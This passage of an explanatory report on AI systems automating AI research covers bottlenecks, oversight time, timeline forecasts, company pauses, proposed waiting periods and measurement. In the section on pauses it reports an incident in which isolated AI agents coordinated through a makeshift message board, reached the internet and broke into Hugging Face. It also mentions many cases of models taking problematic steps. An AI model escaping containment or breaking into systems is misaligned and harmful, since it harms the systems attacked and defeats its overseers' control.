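Past research also gives mixed evidence on whether small tests are reliable. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that growing compute should go mostly into larger models, with relatively little extra data. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models they had used. Following their advice did little harm at the sizes they had tested but more and more in larger runs. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, using models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. A laboratory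 can therefore learn something about large runs from small ones if it compares trends across several sizes instead of results at one.

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Josephson reports that the improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. If this holds for future discoveries, a million AI researchers on a fixed cluster would quickly find the small improvements but struggle to confirm the large ones.

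### Which tasks supply their own feedback

Data could run short even if chips don't. The risk depends on what is needed to check whether a model's work is good.

| Task | Source of feedback | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, speeding up code | A proof checker or a timer | Hardly any, since checks are cheap |
| Finding a better training method | A training run | Chips |
| Treating patients, running a shop, managing a long project | People and events outside the laboratory | Access and waiting time |

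A company that wants to train a model to run a shop could operate 1,000 shops at once and collect plenty of data. But if it takes three months to learn whether a pricing strategy works, the model can revise its strategy based on results only four times a year. Simulating customers would be faster, but the model would learn any mistakes in the simulation.

As in the self-training experiments, a model's own feedback is a poor replacement for human judgement. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their own literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency and style much more than faithfulness to the original.

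Experts disagree about how much AI research depends on new data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data, such as better filtering and training examples. Ho argued in a 2024 study that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data, which would make data less likely to run short. Gundlach and colleagues put the past gain from better data selection at no more than threefold, but left it out of their total because they considered the estimates too uncertain.

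Most tasks in AI research belong in the first two rows of the table, so a lack of data is more likely to hold models back in other jobs. For much of AI research, a lack of data is also a compute problem, because the company has to do training runs to get the missing information.

### The time that training takes

More researchers can't make an experiment finish sooner. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard economic model has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, it would predict almost infinite progress almost immediately. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If ten discoveries have to come in order and each needs a two-week experiment, they take 20 weeks however many researchers work on them.

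Final training runs take longer, but companies can choose how long. If a company shortened a 100-day run to ten days on the same chips, it would use a tenth of the training compute. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, the model would score about 15 points lower, which is roughly a year of progress at the rate before Anthropic's recent acceleration. But the company could train ten models in the time it used to take to train one. That would not be worthwhile today, but it could be if automated researchers were producing a year's worth of improvements every few weeks.

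A company can also save time by keeping an existing pre-trained network and improving it with more reinforcement learning. Better algorithms shorten the training run needed to reach a given level of ability. Training time therefore limits how fast each generation can follow the last, but it doesn't by itself permanently limit how good the models become.

### Human oversight

Automation could also leave a few tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models better technology as both getting more AI research out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. It treats the tasks as complements, so a small remaining share can hold back the whole process. Earlier sections discuss whether AI will take over the hardest of the human tasks, choosing what to research.

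However, people may keep overseeing new models even when AI could do it. The purpose of oversight is to find out whether a new model is trustworthy, and a company gains little assurance of that by having a closely related model check it.

Suppose that developing a model takes 20 weeks and checking its safety takes four. If AI makes development ten times faster, the cycle falls from 24 weeks to six, a fourfold speedup. Even instant development would make the cycle only six times as fast. In the six-week cycle, checking takes up two-thirds of the time instead of a sixth, so the company has a much stronger incentive to cut it short. Rodriguez similarly argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster cycle leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

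AI can speed up part of this work by running tests and searching logs for suspicious behaviour. But Chen and colleagues distinguish checking whether a result meets a goal from deciding what deserves checking, and more tests help mainly with the first. People could still make that decision quickly if they wanted to, so oversight, unlike a chip shortage, will slow the loop only for as long as companies or governments insist on it.

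### METR's search for bottlenecks, and the supply of chips and power

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months.

METR has low confidence in this finding. Its understanding of the bottlenecks "changed several times" as it received more detailed information, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell, for example, how many more chips METR expected the company to have by late 2027.

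Even if METR is right, its finding doesn't settle the dispute between Davidson and his critics, because Anthropic's compute was still growing during the assessment. A company that keeps adding chips can avoid a compute bottleneck whether or not AI researchers could substitute for them. Although the finding is good evidence that progress isn't about to stop, it only weakly supports the claim that progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

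Continued growth depends on things that Anthropic doesn't control. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. New chips need data centres and electricity, but local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Some of that capacity will presumably be built elsewhere, so the effect on the total is smaller than these figures imply, but moving a project takes time.

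Money could also run short. A research budget of $10 billion that triples every year passes $2 trillion after five years, more than any company could raise unless AI had already made the economy much larger. The economist Basil Halperin calls this possibility "running out of GDP".

Nobody has run an experiment to test how well AI labour can substitute for compute, but a slowdown in the supply of chips would come closest. Suppose a laboratory's stock of chips grew by only 20 per cent in a year while the AI labour it could use grew tenfold. If labour is a good substitute for compute, the laboratory's algorithms should improve faster than before. But progress should slow along with chip growth if useful experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies.

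## When forecasters expect it, and what could delay it

Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050. Much of this spread arises because forecasters are predicting different events, some of which could happen years before others.

### What each forecast predicts

Jack Clark gave his odds in May 2026, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's date comes from its *Research acceleration*. Hinton and Clark signed the 28 September white paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), with Bengio, Pachocki and 18 others. Kokotajlo's August estimate appears in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

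| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | about 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An "automated AI researcher" | target of March 2028 |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | AI automates research projects that take months | mid-2028, from "tentative" extrapolations |
| Kokotajlo, in August | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | 50% before 2029 |
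| Metaculus, in July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, in July | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Clark's estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated passes 50 per cent in the second half of 2028. He leaves a 40 per cent chance that it takes longer or never happens.

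OpenAI's date is a target with no stated probability, and the company itself will decide whether it has met the target. Its AI research intern often needed human help when OpenAI announced it in September, so a system that OpenAI calls an automated researcher in 2028 might still depend on people.

An AI that can carry out a project lasting months may not be able to build a successor on its own, because someone may still have to choose the projects. Chan, Winter and colleagues say only that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

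The AI Futures Project's milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher. It could come before Clark's, because a company that prefers an all-AI team to an all-human one might still do best with a mix of humans and AI. In the group's model, AI automates coding first, so the median date for an automated coder can't be later than the median date for the researcher.

The last three rows concern general AI. Metaculus counts an AI as the first general system only if it can assemble a model car and pass several tests of knowledge and conversation. An AI could therefore run a laboratory's research and still not qualify. The forecast date moved later between July 2025 and July 2026, and is now close to where it was in mid-2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Combined with their median of 2050, that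 implies about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

### Why the dates differ

Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI may well automate AI research before most other work, partly because AI companies have unmatched data on their own research. Someone could therefore accept both Clark's odds and Metaculus' date of 2032. Accepting both is harder if full automation of AI research would quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything, so part of the gap between the two forecasts probably reflects doubt that it would.

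Forecasters also extend different trends. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50 per cent time horizon on set tasks at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. If that horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. For real research tasks at OpenAI, Naam gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes. Starting from 15 minutes in October 2026, the same doubling time gives a working month in late 2029, though Naam thinks this horizon has hardly grown. The second date is more than two years later, partly because it uses a stricter success rate and partly because it starts from daily work instead of set tasks.

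The largest differences come from assumptions about feedback. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes about two years of progress in one. Suppose that superintelligence requires another 14 years of progress at the old pace, a number chosen only for illustration:

- If the pace stays at twice the old rate, it takes seven years.
- If the pace doubles each year, it takes three (2 + 4 + 8 = 14).
- If every two years' worth of progress takes half as long as the last, it takes just under two years, because 12 months, six months, three months and so on never add up to more than 24.

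Rodriguez describes the third pattern as the result if the speed-up keeps climbing. METR's estimate of the present pace is compatible with all three.

Chan, Winter and colleagues also calculate the effect of strong feedback, using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. If the return stays that high and nothing else slows progress, they find that progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

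A return of 1.5 and a first doubling of four months give nearly the same answer. The pace reaches ten times its starting value only after ten doublings, so the company has to make its algorithms about a thousand times more efficient on the same chips. Nobody has evidence that the return would stay at 1.5 for that long. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a shortage of experiments could bring it below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say that companies need to release more data to settle it.

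### Who changed their forecast in November

The AI Futures Project made the clearest revision after METR's report of 5 November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. This is at least a year earlier than Kokotajlo's August median. His colleagues must have moved further, since his forecast had been the earliest. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

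Others changed their views on superintelligence, which would come later. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong about the year's speed-up, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research now puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

Ajeya Cotra's often-quoted figure of superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration in AI research compounds, which is the third case in the list above. She calls it a naive extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Mowshowitz also calls his estimate of less than a year to full recursive self-improvement a naive extrapolation, and lists bottlenecks and mistaken estimates among the reasons it might not happen.

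These revisions are not independent. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the community is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married. The forecasters were also all reacting to the same report, and Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted version. Mother Jones adds that even in this community, most people think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

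Several people have checked or disputed METR's result. Ord allows for a one-off jump at Claude Mythos and finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Shlegeris replies that the test scores were the main evidence left after the redactions, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, analysed public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding, but the analysis convinced him. Naam still thinks that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly misleading. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures are older than METR's report, so they can't show whether it would have changed the views of a broader group.

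### Pauses and waiting periods

Companies could also miss these dates on purpose. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work.

OpenAI paused some training after an incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, agents meant to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said this had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control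 Question* (2026).

Amodei had called for slower progress that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risks, if companies used the time to make models safer. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. Three measures affect how soon AI could build its successor:

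- **A delayed training run.** Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.
- **A 14-day wait.** For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage, which calls the rule an experiment. Safety work is exempt.
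- **A legal wait of 60 to 90 days.** This proposed law would stop any frontier company from using a much more capable model to develop the next ones during that time, again with an exemption for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### How much time a wait would buy

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 20 per cent faster than the old one does, a 14-day wait delays it by a little over two days. If the new model would make research three times as fast, the delay is more than nine days. The rule therefore slows research most when models are improving fastest, which fits Amodei's comparison of it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

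The wait also sets a minimum time for each cycle of self-improvement. With a 14-day wait, at most 26 generations a year could each help build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce this to between four and six.

Häggström thinks that 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes that after recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits of 14 days would add up to at most 12 weeks, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to at most 12 to 18 months, which might be roughly the time he asked for.

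A single company's delay has less effect on when anyone first reaches full automation. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if a rival is only slightly behind, it can reach full automation first, and the industry loses less than six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

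### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that it would let a rival country win. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

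Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six waits of 60 to 90 days could use up that lead unless China slowed down too. He wants export controls on chips to preserve the lead, but these make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his first proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global AI governance.

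Others distrust whoever would enforce the limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without saying how to keep them in check. He also expects the largest laboratories to end up writing the rules meant for them and shutting out competitors. The proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so it wouldn't directly burden a start-up like his. But his worry about enforcement is reasonable. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who support ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. They list delayed benefits, such as medical cures, as another drawback of slowing down.

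Critics on the other side include Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its share sale, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could check such claims, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised.

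### What outsiders can measure

A speed limit also requires an agreed way to measure speed. Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on thresholds of ability and cross each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

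OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures over time. However, Pachocki admits that they are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, outsiders can't check the figures either, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Perplexity would show how well a model predicts, but not how much AI contributed to building it.

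For that question, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March. They recommend using several together, since none of them tracks automation perfectly. Companies, METR and others have since published data on some of them:

| Metric | What it would help to establish | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Whether AI could do the work | Results from companies and METR |
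| Randomised trials with and without AI | How much AI really speeds people up | METR's trials with open-source developers |
| Staff surveys | How much staff think it helps | Several results from Anthropic |
| Split of compute between uses | Whether experiments limit progress | Outside estimates, and OpenAI's figure for growth in the share that runs coding models |
| Split of research spending between staff and computing | How far AI is replacing labour | No company figures |
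| Cases where AI undermines its developers' controls | Whether oversight is keeping up | Reports on individual incidents |

The public record of incidents is especially incomplete. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, but companies have described only a few incidents in detail.

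Anthropic has also published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research AI leads, and OpenAI has released success rates for real research tasks. The two can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The most useful missing figure is how companies split their research spending, including the share that goes to AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues asked for this figure, and Chan, Winter and colleagues repeat the request. It would replace the share that Naam assumes when estimating the loop's strength. It would not settle the loop's strength alone, because a company can spend heavily on agents without getting much research from them. The randomised comparisons that Cunningham and colleagues propose would directly test how much agents contribute to research, but no laboratory has published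 one.

Competition makes it harder to publish such data, but not impossible. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies tell governments in confidence how they split compute and spending, and that governments might publish only industry totals. The September paper recommends that policymakers consider making standard reports compulsory, because existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. Anthropic already has some of the necessary data and showed it to METR, but redacted much of it from the public assessment.
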